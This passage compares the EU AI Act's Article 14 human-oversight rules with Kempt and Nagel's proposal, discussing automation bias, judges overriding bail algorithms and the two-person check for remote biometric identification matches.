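The European rule puts more weight on knowledge of the tool. It is based on the assumption that awareness and training will help even competent people avoid relying on a system too much. Haselager and colleagues doubt that people can supervise a system attentively for long periods. Even after AI training, the doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed recommendations than with good ones.

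Both standards protect people's ability to disagree with an AI system, but neither requires evidence that their disagreements improve decisions. The bail judges could override their algorithm, but most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Kempt and Nagel's rule would require a second person only if the first disagreed with the system. The European rule also applies when the first person agrees, so it offers some protection against an expert who accepts a wrong match too easily.
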